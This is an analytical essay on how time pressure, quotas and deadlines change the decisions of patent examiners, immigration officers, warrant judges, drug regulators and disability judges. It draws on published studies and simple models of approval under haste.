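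Signing authority can't explain the whole rise in grant rates, since 6.6 of the 10.3 points came before examiners had any. Supervisors might still relax informally as a junior colleague moves up. Frakes and Wasserman's better reply is that, to produce the observed pattern, supervisors would have to relax abruptly at each promotion and then become steadily stricter until the next one, and it is hard to see why they would. They also argue that an examiner who was merely slacking would have no particular reason to cut back on obviousness rejections. This argument is much weaker, because those rejections take the most work and a slacker would avoid them.

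Two findings give no sign that the office promotes examiners when their grant rates are climbing, which could happen because granting is quick and quick examiners meet their targets. Among examiners who took at least four years to reach grade 14 and then stayed there for at least four, grant rates fell gradually before the promotion, rose by 1.8 points in the two years after it, and then fell gradually again, though the later decline was too small to be statistically reliable. Examiners who rose quickly from grade 12 to grade 14 also granted, if anything, fewer patents than those who rose slowly.

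The estimates for the lower grades are less certain. Only 16% of examiners stay at grade 7 for more than a year, so separating the effects of experience and promotion at that grade relies on this minority. Examiners who are promoted faster may respond differently. Few examiners went through every grade during the study, so the estimates for different promotions come partly from different people.

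When the researchers kept only examiners who had climbed from grade 7 to grade 14, 48,936 applications remained. The overall rise was 10.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 16, and the first two promotions had no clear effect. A larger group followed from grade 11 to grade 14 showed a rise of 9.7 points. Both results are close to the 10.3 points in the table and suggest that the headline figure of 18.6 is too high.

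Senior examiners might also receive better applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a small group that handles one technology, although they sometimes consider an examiner's backlog. If senior examiners were receiving better applications, other features of the caseload should also change with grade. The share of applications with an earlier foreign filing barely changed as examiners were promoted. The share from large companies increased slightly at the lowest grades and was flat from grade 11 upwards.

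The size of the effect also depends on when the examiner's grade is measured, because an application can take years and she may be promoted partway through. The main results use her grade at the end of the application. When the researchers used her grade at the first decision instead, they found the same pattern but a smaller rise.

These checks make it likely that having less time per application caused a good part of the increase. Moving from grade 7 to grade 14 cuts an examiner's time per application by almost half, and about 10 points is a reasonable estimate of the total effect of that move. The effect of time alone is probably somewhat smaller, because examiners are also supervised less at the last two steps, and nobody has managed to separate out the effect of supervision.

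### Experience, or skill at negotiating?

Before Frakes and Wasserman, researchers had data on examiners' experience but not their grades. As Frakes and Wasserman recount, Lemley and Sampat (2012) studied 10,000 applications filed in January 2001 and found that grant rates rose steadily with examiners' years of service. Lemley and Sampat recognised that promotions, or differences between examiners who stay and those who leave, might explain the rise, but they couldn't determine whether they did because they had applications from only one month and no record of promotions.

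Frakes and Wasserman reproduced the pattern in their own data and tested what explained it. In their first comparison, examiners with 14 or more years of service had a grant rate 33.5 percentage points higher than beginners. Allowing for the year examiners joined and how long they eventually stayed cut the gap to 10.7 points, mainly because those who joined in the early 1990s had always granted more often. Allowing for grade cut it to 3.3 points, and comparing each examiner only with herself removed it entirely.

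A chapter by Wilson-deGrazia, Nicholas Pairolero and Mike Teodorescu poses a more serious challenge. Wilson-deGrazia did much of the work while employed at the Patent Office, which gave him access to internal data but is also a reason to read the chapter closely, since it largely defends the office. The chapter examines applications that examiners allow at the first decision. Critics call these "rubber stamps" and have taken their frequency among senior examiners as a sign of careless work.

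Some patents granted without a formal rejection still involve real examination. An examiner who sees a patentable invention behind a badly drafted claim can contact the applicant, agree on new wording and allow the application. The patent office calls this an examiner's amendment. In one case, the examiner and applicant replaced "which may include" with "selected from" in a claim about surfactants, the active ingredients of detergents. This narrowed the claim to products that contained one of two listed types, neither of which had been required before.

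The researchers had data on 4.64 million applications that received a first decision between 2001 and 2017. Examiners allowed 8.8% of them at that point, about a quarter of those with an amendment. For their preferred comparison, they kept only applications with no earlier US or foreign version, decided within three years of the examiner's latest promotion. The table shows how many percentage points higher the first-decision allowance rate for these applications was at other grades than at grade 9.

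| Grade | All first-decision allowances | Allowances without an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +0.37 | +0.12 |
| 12 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| 13 | +0.78 | +0.09 |
| 14 | +3.28 | +1.95 |

Without amendments, the differences at grades 11 to 13 are too small to distinguish from zero, and the effect of experience disappears. At grade 14, amendments account for about 40% of the gap. The abstract's claim that this kind of learning "mostly accounts" for the rise is fair for the middle grades but too strong for grade 14, where the increase was by far the largest. The result for the middle grades also depends on which applications one counts. Across all 4.64 million applications, unamended allowances were between 0.4 and 0.9 percentage points more common at grades 11 to 13 than at grade 9, and 4 points more common at grade 14.

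It is also unclear whether an amendment is as thorough as the rejection it replaces. The researchers measured how many words examination added to the shortest independent claim, since longer claims usually cover less. Amendments added about 15 fewer words than a single rejection followed by an allowance. That comparison may be unfair, because examiners probably choose amendments for applications that need little fixing. The researchers tried to correct for this using each examiner's tendency to amend her other applications. The difference was then no longer statistically significant, but the estimate was so imprecise that amendments could still have added up to ten fewer words. Amendments added 22 words on average, and at least half of them didn't lengthen the shortest claim at all. Word counts are a rough guide, as the surfactant example shows, and they give only weak support to the claim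 that quality was the same.

Negotiation is also partly linked to time pressure. An amendment earns the examiner both counts at once and spares her another round of argument, so it becomes more attractive as her hours shrink. The researchers therefore predicted that senior examiners would use amendments more, and they did. Some of what looks like learned skill may be a sensible response to having less time. If quality holds up, negotiating is one of the better responses, since applicants also wait less than half as long for a patent after the first decision.

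The two studies differ mainly in what they measure. First-decision allowances isolate the examiner's choice, before the applicant can argue, redraft or give up. Final grants also depend on the applicant's persistence, but they cover the whole examination. Examiners allowed 8.8% of applications at the first decision in one dataset and eventually granted 68% in the other, so most patents are not allowed at the first decision. Wilson-deGrazia and his co-authors acknowledge that their results may not apply to later rounds.

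Between grades 9 and 14, final grants rise by 7.7 points with experience controlled. Amendments at the first decision explain about 1.3 points in the preferred sample. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves most of the rise unexplained. Senior examiners may also negotiate better in later rounds, which neither study measured. For now, the chapter gives good reason not to assume that every quick allowance is careless, but much weaker reason to doubt that shorter hours raise the grant rate.

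### Higher targets and more checking in 2026

In October 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began using a new appraisal plan for examiners. An examiner now needs to meet 100% of her production target to be rated "fully successful", up from 95%, and one who reaches 95% to 99% is rated "marginal". According to the USPTO, production now counts for 40% of the overall rating, up from 30%. The weight on quality also rose by 10 percentage points, while the weight on handling cases promptly fell from 30% to 10%.

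A grade 14 examiner with a 25-hour expectancy could previously spend an average of 19.5 hours per application and keep the rating. Under the higher threshold, she has 18.5 hours. Grade 15 examiners lose more time because their position factor has also risen, from 1.35 to 1.45. With the same expectancy, they now have 17.2 hours, 12% less than before.

Other changes reduce the time examiners get for some applications. Examiners used to get an extra hour for each interview with an applicant, but now need a supervisor's approval to claim more than one hour per round of examination. They get an extra hour for reading the applicant's list of prior art only if it contains at least 50 references, whereas ten pages used to be enough. They may also get 1.5 counts instead of two for an application that another country's office has already found allowable, if it comes through a fast-track scheme, though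 such cases make up under 2% of filings.

The office has increased supervision at the same time. Supervisors must now review at least four decisions per examiner in depth each quarter, up from two. They must also do a shorter check of every first decision by examiners with signing authority before it goes out, covering the independent claims and any others the examiner proposes to allow. In the years that Frakes and Wasserman studied, promotion to grade 14 brought both less time and less supervision, whereas senior examiners now have less time but more supervision.

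Their findings suggest that the shorter hours will raise grant rates, while the extra checks could lower them by catching weak allowances. These effects may cancel out, so little change in the overall rate wouldn't show that the higher target was harmless. The extra checks also take up supervisors' time and add a queue to their work if they must clear every senior examiner's first decisions.

Comparing grades 14 and 15 before and after October 2025 would help separate the effects. Both groups face the same new threshold and the same checks, but only grade 15 has the higher position factor, which by itself cuts hours by 7%. The promotion from partial signing authority to grade 14 reduced time by a similar proportion, and grant rates rose by 1.8 points. If time was the main reason for that rise, grade 15 examiners should now start granting patents somewhat more often relative to grade 14 examiners.

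## Does haste always push reviewers toward approval?

Whether haste pushes reviewers toward approval depends mainly on the default outcome. A patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent, but for other reviewers the default is refusal, so haste should make them refuse more.

### Searching for a reason to refuse

Suppose a share b of the items in a queue is bad, meaning that a full review would refuse them. The reviewer searches each item for grounds to refuse it and approves if she finds none. In a bad item, her chance of finding the grounds within time t is

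1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time she would need on average to find them. She approves all the good items, plus the bad ones whose faults she missed:

approval rate = (1 − b) + b × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose a reviewer has 1,000 applications, 300 of them bad, and τ is 10 hours. With 20 hours per application, she catches 259 of the bad ones and approves the other 41 along with the 700 good ones. Her approval rate is 74%, and about 5.5% of her approvals are false. If her employer cuts the time to 10 hours per application, she catches only 190 bad applications and approves the other 110. Her approval rate rises by only seven points, to 81%, but the number of false approvals grows by a factor of 2.7, and they now make up 13.6% of her approvals.

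Haste can't raise the approval rate by more than the share of items that a careful reviewer would have refused. If only 3% of items are bad, a reviewer who stopped reading and approved everything would go from approving 97% to approving 100%. When most items in a queue are good, a steady approval rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are still reading carefully.

The model assumes that every bad item is equally hard to catch and that an hour of searching is as productive late in the review as at the start. In practice some faults are easier to find than others, so reviewers probably catch more in the early minutes than the formula implies, and fewer in the later hours. The model also keeps b fixed, although applicants who learn that reviewers are rushed may start sending in weaker applications.

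The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewer never rejects a good item. A hurried examiner could write a vague rejection. Frakes and Wasserman thought this unlikely to become more common as examiners get less time, because a grant is still quicker and an applicant who can easily answer a weak rejection will soon return and take up more of the examiner's time. Their argument is less convincing for a first-round rejection written just before a deadline, because the examiner gets credit now and faces the extra work later.

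### When refusal is the default

Now suppose the reviewer must find positive evidence before she can approve, and refuses if she finds none. She never approves a bad item, but she refuses any good item whose evidence she didn't find in time:

approval rate = (1 − b) × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

With the same 30% of bad items and the same τ of 10 hours, the two rules give very different results:

| Hours per item | Approval rate if she approves by default | Share of approvals that are false | Approval rate if she refuses by default | Share of refusals that are false |
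|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 71% | 0.8% | 69% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 74% | 5.5% | 61% | 24.0% |
| 10 | 81% | 13.6% | 44% | 46.2% |
| 5 | 88% | 20.6% | 28% | 58.6% |

With plenty of time, the default hardly matters, and both approval rates are close to the 70% of items that deserve approval. Cutting the time from 20 hours to 10 raises approvals by seven percentage points when the default is to approve and lowers them by 16 when the default is to refuse. The drop is larger because this queue has more good items to refuse wrongly than bad items to approve wrongly.

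In appeals courts, the default works against the person asking. A trial court's ruling normally stands unless the appeal judges find something wrong with it, so appellants are worse off when judges look less closely. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) cites work by the legal scholar Bert Huang on American appeals courts that received a surge of immigration cases after the attacks of September 2001. Huang's results suggest that the overloaded courts began to find fewer problems with trial court rulings in civil cases, even though civil cases were not part of the surge. Refusal can also be the quick answer in private companies, as when an insurer lets its doctors deny claims in bulk.

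Some reviewers have no default. A moderator who can approve or refuse an item without explaining either choice has to guess when she runs out of time, and she will be right most often if she guesses the more common answer. When 70% of items are good, for example, approving the unresolved ones is right 70% of the time. If she guesses this way, haste would raise approvals in a queue where most items are good and lower them in one where most are bad. In the drift-diffusion model, the tally of evidence starts closer to the threshold for the more common answer, and this bias has more effect when time pressure moves the thresholds closer together. People's tendency to miss rare targets in visual searches is consistent with this.

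The better guess also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be for the reviewer. If 70% of items are good, refusing is the better guess when she expects a false approval to be more than 2.3 times as bad for her as a false refusal.

### Why reviewers lean toward one answer

Reviewers don't always follow the legal presumption about what to do when evidence is missing. American police who want a search warrant must show a judge "probable cause", roughly a reasonable basis for believing that they will find evidence of a crime. If they don't, the judge should refuse, but several things push judges toward approval.

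The simplest factor is effort. If approving takes a click and refusing takes a written explanation, a reviewer who is behind will be tempted to approve borderline items, whatever the legal default. An employer can test for this by requiring the same justification for both decisions and checking whether the approval rate changes.

Reviewers may also favour the decision they are less likely to be blamed for. A judge who reviews a warrant application hears only from the police. She will deal with the same officers again, while the person they want to search usually doesn't know about the application and can't object. De Figueiredo and colleagues also found no sign that judges routinely learn whether the searches they approved found anything. Blame can also push reviewers toward refusal. An immigration officer might worry far more about admitting one dangerous person than about turning away many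 harmless ones.

Reviewers may also care less about mistakes that somebody else can correct. In a 1979 survey that de Figueiredo and colleagues quote, some Virginia judges reasoned that magistrates should generally issue warrants, because the police knew the facts best and a judge would consider the merits if the case came to trial. That safeguard seems to be weak. In a study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, defendants asked the court to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A court also cannot undo the search. A wrongly refused warrant is easier to fix, because the officer can rewrite and resubmit the application.

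### Immigration officers with half an hour per interview

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) processes more than six million applications a year for citizenship, permanent residence, work permits and other benefits. In 2010, Senator Charles Grassley asked the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general whether pressure to process cases was hindering fraud detection, and whether the agency encouraged its officers to approve applications without a thorough review. The inspector general's staff interviewed 147 managers and employees and received 256 responses to an online survey of officers in district and field offices.

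The DHS Office of Inspector General's *The Effects of USCIS Adjudication Procedures and Policies on Fraud Detection* (2012) suggests that officers were badly short of time. Only 25 of 251 officers said they had enough time to interview applicants. They generally had to complete 12 to 15 interviews a day, and most of those who spoke to the inspectors said they had to finish each one in less than 30 minutes. Fifteen half-hour interviews take seven and a half hours, which leaves almost no time to read the files first, and some officers came in early to do so.

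About a quarter of the officers, 63 of 254, said they had been pressured to approve questionable applications. For an officer at one of the agency's large service centres, approving also took much less time and effort than the alternatives, which were to ask for more evidence, refer the case to the fraud unit, announce an intention to refuse, or refuse with a detailed justification. One officer told the inspectors that a rushed colleague was likely to "grant and just move on".

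This is what the search model predicts hurried officers will do, but it is weak evidence that haste caused many false approvals, because pressure to approve isn't the same as pressure to be quick. Some officers said supervisors had made them approve particular cases against their will, which could happen in an office with no backlog. Many officers who handled citizenship applications had already told a Justice Department inquiry in 2000 that they felt pressure to approve cases as well as to complete them.

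The survey also didn't compare officers who had more time with officers who had less, and officers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The DHS Office of Inspector General cautioned that the accounts might not reflect the experience of most officers. No officer gave the inspectors a case where the agency granted a benefit to someone who posed a terrorist or national security threat, but that is a much narrower test than whether approvals were correct.

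Immigration lawyers attacked the report. Paparelli (2012), in *The DHS Inspector General Report on Fraud Detection at USCIS*, called for a statistically valid review that also included the views of people outside the agency. The American Immigration Lawyers Association, in its response *Senator Grassley the Puppetmaster*, complained of an enormous gulf between the report and what was happening to its members' clients. These lawyers represent applicants and so have an interest in the outcome, but the demand for better statistics was fair. Grassley had asked about careless approvals, so the inquiry could easily have overlooked careless refusals.

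### Three minutes per search warrant

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records, to the second, when a judge opens each application and when she decides it. De Figueiredo and colleagues obtained these times for 33,465 applications submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Excluding applications that police withdrew, judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and one approval in ten took under 57 seconds.

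The median approved application contained 979 words, which would take an average adult about four minutes to read, but the median approval took 2 minutes and 50 seconds. Judges probably read legal forms faster than most people, and some of the text is standard wording they have seen many times. Even so, the researchers concluded that judges had skimmed or not finished at least half of the applications they approved. Leaving out resubmitted applications, which a judge might reasonably check more quickly, added only three seconds to the median approval time.

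Refusals took longer, with a median of 6 minutes and 54 seconds. The times fit better with judges who expect to approve an application and slow down only when something looks wrong than with judges who start from the legal default. Judges who started from the default might refuse faster than they approve, because one missing element is enough to refuse a warrant, but they have to check every element before approving it. The extra work of refusing may add to the difference, since a judge has to give a reason to refuse but can approve by sending back a mostly pre-filled warrant. The refused applications may also have been longer or more complicated, but the researchers couldn't check because they only had the text of approved applications.

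The study doesn't show that haste caused the approvals. Three minutes is how long judges took, and nobody set it as a limit or gave them less time for some warrants than for others. Strong applications are quick to approve, so speed and approval would go together even if every decision were right. Quick reviews also long predate Utah's electronic system. Researchers who watched 84 warrant proceedings in 1980 recorded a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

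Comparing judges doesn't settle the question. Some approved nearly every application while colleagues in the same district approved fewer than 80%, but the lenient judges may have received different applications from the strict ones. Judges review warrants in shifts, which might have made their caseloads roughly comparable, but several police officers told the researchers that they often held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty.

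De Figueiredo and colleagues looked for mistakes in 231 randomly chosen approved warrants and found several with thin or inadequate grounds. They then read 40 that judges had approved within a minute. One of these, approved in 39 seconds, allowed police to seize a rose gold iPhone but didn't name its owner or say where it was, so as written, it covered anyone's rose gold iPhone. Examples like this show that some bad applications get through. But the researchers didn't report what share of the approvals were wrong, and they read the warrants knowing that a judge had approved them. The Utah judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies.

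Under the search model, the approval rate doesn't determine how many approvals were false. Judges refused about 7 of every 100 first applications. If 7 of every 100 should have been refused, the judges may have caught them all, in which case three minutes was enough. If 30 should have been refused, they missed at least 23, and about a quarter of their approvals were false. Both possibilities fit the recorded approval rate and review times equally well. Choosing between them would require an audit sample, which in Utah could include only approvals because the state deletes refused applications within months. The immigration inspectors had officers' opinions but no second decisions on their cases, so they couldn't say how many approvals were false, or whether the rushed officers were also turning away people who qualified.

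## What do reviewers do as a deadline approaches?

A reviewer with a two-week quota usually gains nothing by finishing an item on the second day instead of the last, so work tends to pile up at the end of the period. Deadline bunching is this concentration of completed decisions just before a quota period or legal time limit ends.

American patent examiners used to finish many of their reviews on the day they were due. Their two-week quota periods generally end on a Monday, and from 2008 to 2010 grade 14 examiners finished 41.5% of their first reviews on that last day, according to *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2024). An even pace over the ten working days would have put about 10% there.

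The examiners also allowed only 5% of the applications they reviewed on the last day, compared with 23% on other days. The rush at the deadline made them refuse more, which is surprising because examiners grant more patents when promotion cuts their hours per application.

### Why work piles up

Some bunching is procrastination, which economists often explain by present bias, a tendency to give today's effort more weight than the same effort later. Suppose the cost of a day's work is the square of the amount done, and a reviewer counts future effort at only a fraction β of its true cost. Each morning she has R units of work left and n days to do it, and she intends to spread whatever she doesn't do today evenly over the remaining days. The amount h that seems best to her today is

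h = βR / (n − 1 + β)

If β is 1, she does a tenth of the work on each of ten days. If β is 0.7, she does 7% on the first day, 13% on the ninth and 18% on the tenth, because each morning she wrongly expects to work harder from the next day on. She would leave 42% for the last day only if she gave future effort about a third of the weight she gives present effort. But completed reviews can bunch near the deadline more than effort does, because a review begun in the first week may not be ready until the second.

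A reviewer may also do the easy items first and save the hard ones for last. She might be procrastinating on the unpleasant work, or she might want more time to look for evidence on close calls.

Finally, a reviewer may hold back finished work. An examiner who has met this period's target could save a completed review for the next period, when she might fall short. This delays the decision but doesn't affect how carefully she made it.

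These explanations have different consequences for applicants. If reviewers only rearrange their work, spreading it evenly would change when each decision comes out but not the overall mix of decisions. If procrastination leads to a rush, some applicants get a worse review than they would have had earlier in the fortnight. The US Commerce Department raised concerns about procrastination after seeing figures on late completions, but Frakes and Wasserman (2020), in *Procrastination at the Patent Office?*, pointed out that bunching alone doesn't prove procrastination.

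### A rejection that buys time

An examiner who is short of credits on the last Monday can write what Frakes and Wasserman call a "shotgun" rejection. She might say that an invention isn't new and cite a scientific article that plainly doesn't describe it. She gets credit for a first decision straight away. The applicant then points out the mistake, and she examines the application properly in the next round.

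A hasty grant would have earned examiners more credit, but they couldn't have corrected it later. They chose rejection instead, which suggests they cared about the final decision, or at least worried that a bad patent would be traced back to them.

If this account is right, applications that examiners rejected in the rush should do much better in later rounds, and they did. Frakes and Wasserman compared each grade 14 examiner's last-day reviews with her reviews on other days. In the years before 2011, the first-round allowance rate was about 10 to 20 percentage points lower for last-day reviews, but the share of applications that examiners eventually allowed was only 1.2 to 3.2 points lower.

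Examiners were also more likely to follow a last-day review with a second "non-final" rejection, which raises new grounds and often means the first review was incomplete. In their 2020 study, Frakes and Wasserman had found that the bunching and the last-day rejections increased when examiners began working from home. This fits procrastination better than sorting, because less daily supervision makes it easier to put work off but gives examiners no obvious reason to review applications in a different order.

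The main harm was delay. Before 2011, applications first reviewed on the last day of the period took over 150 days longer to finish, counting from that review, than those first reviewed on the first day. A few applicants may also have lost patents they deserved, because some people abandon an application after a rejection, which leaves a hasty mistake uncorrected.

### Rewarding examiners for every day

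In 2011 the Patent Office kept its two-week quota and began rewarding examiners for processing decisions in fewer days. The average number of days an examiner took to process her decisions determined 20% of her performance score. Examiners who met the targets could earn a quarterly bonus of 0.25% to 0.75% of salary, and a further 0.5% to 1% if they kept meeting them for four quarters. An examiner with a review ready on 1 April and a quota deadline on 12 April now had a reason to submit it at once.

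The share of first reviews that grade 14 examiners finished on the last day had been between 40% and 48% in every year before the change. It fell to about 26% in 2011 and stayed in the low twenties. These are the averages for the three years on either side:

| Grade 14 examiners | 2008–2010, last day | 2008–2010, other days | 2012–2014, last day | 2012–2014, other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first reviews | 41.5% | 58.5% | 21.4% | 78.6% |
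| Allowed at first review | 5.0% | 23.4% | 18.1% | 18.2% |
| Eventually allowed | 73.8% | 78.2% | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Days from first review to outcome | 333 | 252 | 262 | 240 |
| Outcome conflicts with European decision | 32.8% | 31.9% | 28.6% | 28.8% |

Some bunching remained after the change, since 21% is still about twice what an even pace would produce. But decisions were no longer harsher on the last day, and the first-round allowance rate varied by only 0.2 percentage points across the two-week period. Last-day applications still took 22 days longer to finish on average, down from 81 days before the change.

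The new rewards probably caused the change, given the timing. The office introduced them in the quarter that began in April 2011, and most of the fall in last-day completions came in May and June. Before that, the gap in first-round allowances between the last day and other days had, if anything, been widening.

Other reforms explain the drop in bunching less well. Frakes and Wasserman report in *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* that the office gave every examiner two more hours per application in February 2010. Grade 14 examiners still finished at least 40% of that year's first reviews on the last day. The small increase in time didn't remove the bunching, but changing the reward for finishing early removed much of it. The office also clarified in October 2010 that its quality checks would consider first reviews, but it doesn't use those checks to appraise individual examiners.

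### How much of it was sorting?

Frakes and Wasserman think sorting explains very little of the old pattern. Before the reform, examiners did tend to review applications with narrower claims early in the period and broader ones later. But the daily pattern of allowances hardly changed when they controlled for the number and length of the claims.

That is a limited test, because claim length is a weak indicator of whether an application is borderline. An examiner may be able to recognize a borderline application after reading about the invention and running a quick search, but neither step would appear in the data.

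The figures in the table are also consistent with more sorting than the researchers suggest. Before the reform, grade 14 examiners allowed 15.8% of applications at the first review. If they had merely been saving likely rejections for the last day, smoothing the work would not have changed that rate. If the last-day applications had been like the others and only the rush had lowered their allowance rate, ending the rush should have raised the overall rate to about 23.4%. The rate after the reform was 18.2%, roughly a third of the way from 15.8% to 23.4%.

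The calculation is rough, because applications and allowance rates change over the years for other reasons. Even so, the allowance rate on the other days fell from 23.4% to 18.2%, as one would expect if examiners had previously been picking out easy grants early in the period. Sorting and rushed rejections probably both mattered, but the published figures aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

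Holding back finished work is unlikely to be the main explanation, because a delay in handing in sound reviews wouldn't explain why they needed extra rounds of correction. Examiners may still have held back some reviews. The data record when an examiner completed a review in the office's system, not how long a finished draft had been waiting.

### Did the daily reward make examiners less accurate?

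Constant pressure to finish sooner could have made every review a little worse, even those far from a deadline. Comparing accuracy before and after 2011 wouldn't show whether it did, because much else changed at the Patent Office over those years, including the two extra hours.

Frakes and Wasserman therefore compared examiners at grade 14 with those at grade 11 and below. Junior examiners receive credit only once a supervisor approves their decisions, so they have less control over when they receive it, and the new reward should have affected grade 14 examiners more strongly. The researchers left out grades 12 and 13 because the reform also changed when the office credited those examiners for speed.

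In simplified form, they estimated

effect = (change at grade 14) − (change at grade 11 and below)

The two groups showed no sign of diverging before 2011. From that year on, the time from first review to outcome fell more at grade 14 than in the other group, and first-round allowances rose more. The changes were also larger in the technical units where examiners had bunched most. These results support the view that some last-day rejections had been wasteful, because sorting alone would not have lengthened the average application's examination.

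The researchers again measured accuracy against European decisions on the same inventions, this time counting a US decision as an error if one office granted a patent that the other refused. The gap in errors between the two groups of examiners showed no trend before or after the reform. The number of working examiners at grade 14 didn't fall relative to the lower grades either, so there was no sign that the extra pressure was driving people out.

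The new reward also applied to junior examiners, so the difference between the groups doesn't measure the reform's full effect. If the reward made both groups equally careless, the comparison would not show it. The comparison would also be skewed if supervisors began taking more or less time to approve junior examiners' work. The researchers know of no reason why they would have, but can't rule it out.

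The accuracy result is also based on 407,144 applications with a European counterpart, about a quarter of the number used for the other results. Because conflicts with European decisions occur in around 30% of cases, a small loss of accuracy could go unnoticed. But there is no sign of a large one, and raw conflicts at grade 14 fell from 32.4% to 28.8%.

The 2011 change shows that an office can reduce a last-minute rush by rewarding people for finishing earlier. It doesn't show that reviewers can do more work in the same time without making more mistakes, because it didn't change the number of credits examiners had to earn. The appraisal plan that the Patent Office adopted in October 2025 gives less weight to promptness and more to production. If the daily reward kept work from bunching, last-day completions may rise again.

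### Drug approvals before a deadline

Drug regulators can become more likely to approve a drug when they are rushed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for reviewing new drugs since 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) examined drugs approved just before those dates.

Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008) that the deadlines sped up approval but that the FDA approved many drugs "right up against the deadline". The researchers found that these drugs were more likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons, or to need changes to their labels or manufacturing. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers later published a correction, so the original estimates are not a reliable measure of the size of the difference.

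Even a firm association could have two explanations. Reviewers may have cut corners to meet the deadline, but difficult applications also take longer, so drugs with doubtful safety records would tend to reach the deadline anyway. The same problem arises with patent examiners who save close calls for last, but the FDA study had no reform like the one in 2011 to help separate the two explanations.

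Reviewers in a rush don't always choose the decision that is easier to correct. A patent examiner who rejects an application in haste can easily correct the mistake in the next round, but a drug regulator who approves in haste may have to withdraw a medicine that people are already taking. The FDA can also meet its deadline by sending the company a list of problems instead of approving the drug, but this prolongs the case and invites complaints from the company and patients.

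Calendar dates can act as informal deadlines. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li (2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged at the end of the month, in December and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious side effects. The researchers suggest that regulators reviewed applications less strictly while trying to finish pending work before these dates.

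Month-ends are a useful comparison because they fall at different points in different drugs' reviews, so hard applications shouldn't be decided then more often just because they take longer. Reviewers could still choose which applications to finish before a holiday. Side-effect reports are also an imperfect measure of mistaken approvals, since widely used drugs get more reports. Reviewers might also have approved the same drug, with the same risks, after a full review.

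### Judges and emergency physicians

Publicity can create a deadline even for reviewers who can't lose pay or their jobs for missing it. Federal trial judges in the United States have life tenure, but twice a year the courts publish a list of each judge's motions pending for more than six months and cases pending for more than three years. Miguel de Figueiredo, Alexandra Lahav and Peter Siegelman found that judges decided more motions and closed more cases just before the cut-off dates for this "six-month list".

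Granting a motion and denying it both take it off the list, so the deadline itself gives judges no reason to prefer either ruling. The patent quota, by contrast, gave examiners credit for a weak rejection and let them postpone the hard part. A judge in a hurry may still favour whichever ruling is easier to write or less likely to bring the case back to her, and which ruling that is will depend on the kind of motion. A surge in rulings isn't enough to show whether judges rushed them, since a judge might have finished most of the work earlier and signed the order in the last week.

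The end of a shift can also act as a deadline. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (2018), David Chan found that emergency physicians accepted fewer new patients near the end of their shifts. They spent less time on the patients they did accept, but ordered more tests and treatment and admitted more of them to the hospital.

A physician with an hour left in a shift may not have time to see whether a patient's symptoms pass. Admitting the patient lets other doctors decide later, much as a hasty rejection let a patent examiner put off her real decision to the next round. An unnecessary admission is safer than sending home someone who is seriously ill, but it uses a bed and costs far more than another hour of the physician's time. Chan's comparison looks at patients who arrived near the end of a shift, so it doesn't separate the effect of the approaching deadline from that of any tiredness the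 physician had built up by then.

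## What do case quotas do to disability and immigration decisions?

In October 2007, the chief administrative law judge at the US Social Security Administration set a goal of 500 to 700 decisions a year for each of the agency's disability judges. The agency wanted to reduce its backlog, and 56% of the judges were deciding fewer than 500 at the time. The US Justice Department set a target of 700 decisions a year for each immigration judge in 2018, and the British Home Office set individual targets for staff who handle asylum claims in 2023.

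The disability judges complained that haste produced more approvals. One would expect it to produce more refusals, because applicants in all three systems generally have to prove their case, which makes refusal the default outcome.

A disability judge hears claims that a state agency has already refused. She works through up to five questions in order, stopping as soon as an answer settles the case. Is the claimant doing substantial paid work? Is the condition severe and long-lasting? Does it match the agency's list of disabling conditions? Can the claimant still do a past job? If not, can the claimant do any other job? A claimant whose condition matches the list wins at the third question. If it doesn't match, the judge has to work out from the evidence what the claimant can still do.

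A judge working 2,000 hours a year can spend four hours on each case, including the hearing, to reach 500 decisions, or just under three hours to reach 700. Some judges far exceeded the goal. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of ALJ Workload Trends*, 1,398 judges closed between 1 and 3,620 cases each in fiscal year 2010. Those who closed very few were often new or had other duties. A judge who closed 3,620 cases in 2,000 hours would have averaged 33 minutes on each.

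### Why awards are quicker

The judges' union and three of its members sued the Social Security Administration in 2013. Ohlemacher (2013), in *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'*, reported their claim that judges sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, to clear cases faster. A judge can explain an award more briefly than a denial because nobody appeals an award to the courts, while a denial has to be written to survive a claimant's appeal.

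An example with invented hours shows how strongly a quota can favour the quicker decision. Suppose an award takes three hours and a refusal takes five, and two equally careful judges each work 1,800 hours a year. One awards benefits in 80% of her cases and decides 529 cases a year. The other awards them in 40% and decides 429. To meet a quota of 500 without spending less time on either kind of case, the second judge would have to raise her award rate to 70%. She could also keep her award rate and spend 14% less time on every case.

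Writing for a federal appeals court in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin*, Posner (2015) rejected the union's claim. He assumed for the sake of argument that the goal was a quota and that it led to more awards. But the agency hadn't wanted more awards and was under pressure to spend less. In his view, the law protecting judges' independence didn't cover the unintended effects of a genuine production target. He compared the judges to poultry workers who debone each chicken less carefully when the conveyor belt speeds up. He did think an extreme rule, such as a 15-minute limit on hearings, could raise a serious constitutional question.

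The court decided the case on legal grounds, so nobody had to prove that the quota changed any decisions. Posner did mention evidence that the judges who decided the most cases also made awards in a higher share of them. As the example of the two judges shows, that pattern would appear even without a quota, because generous judges finish each case sooner.

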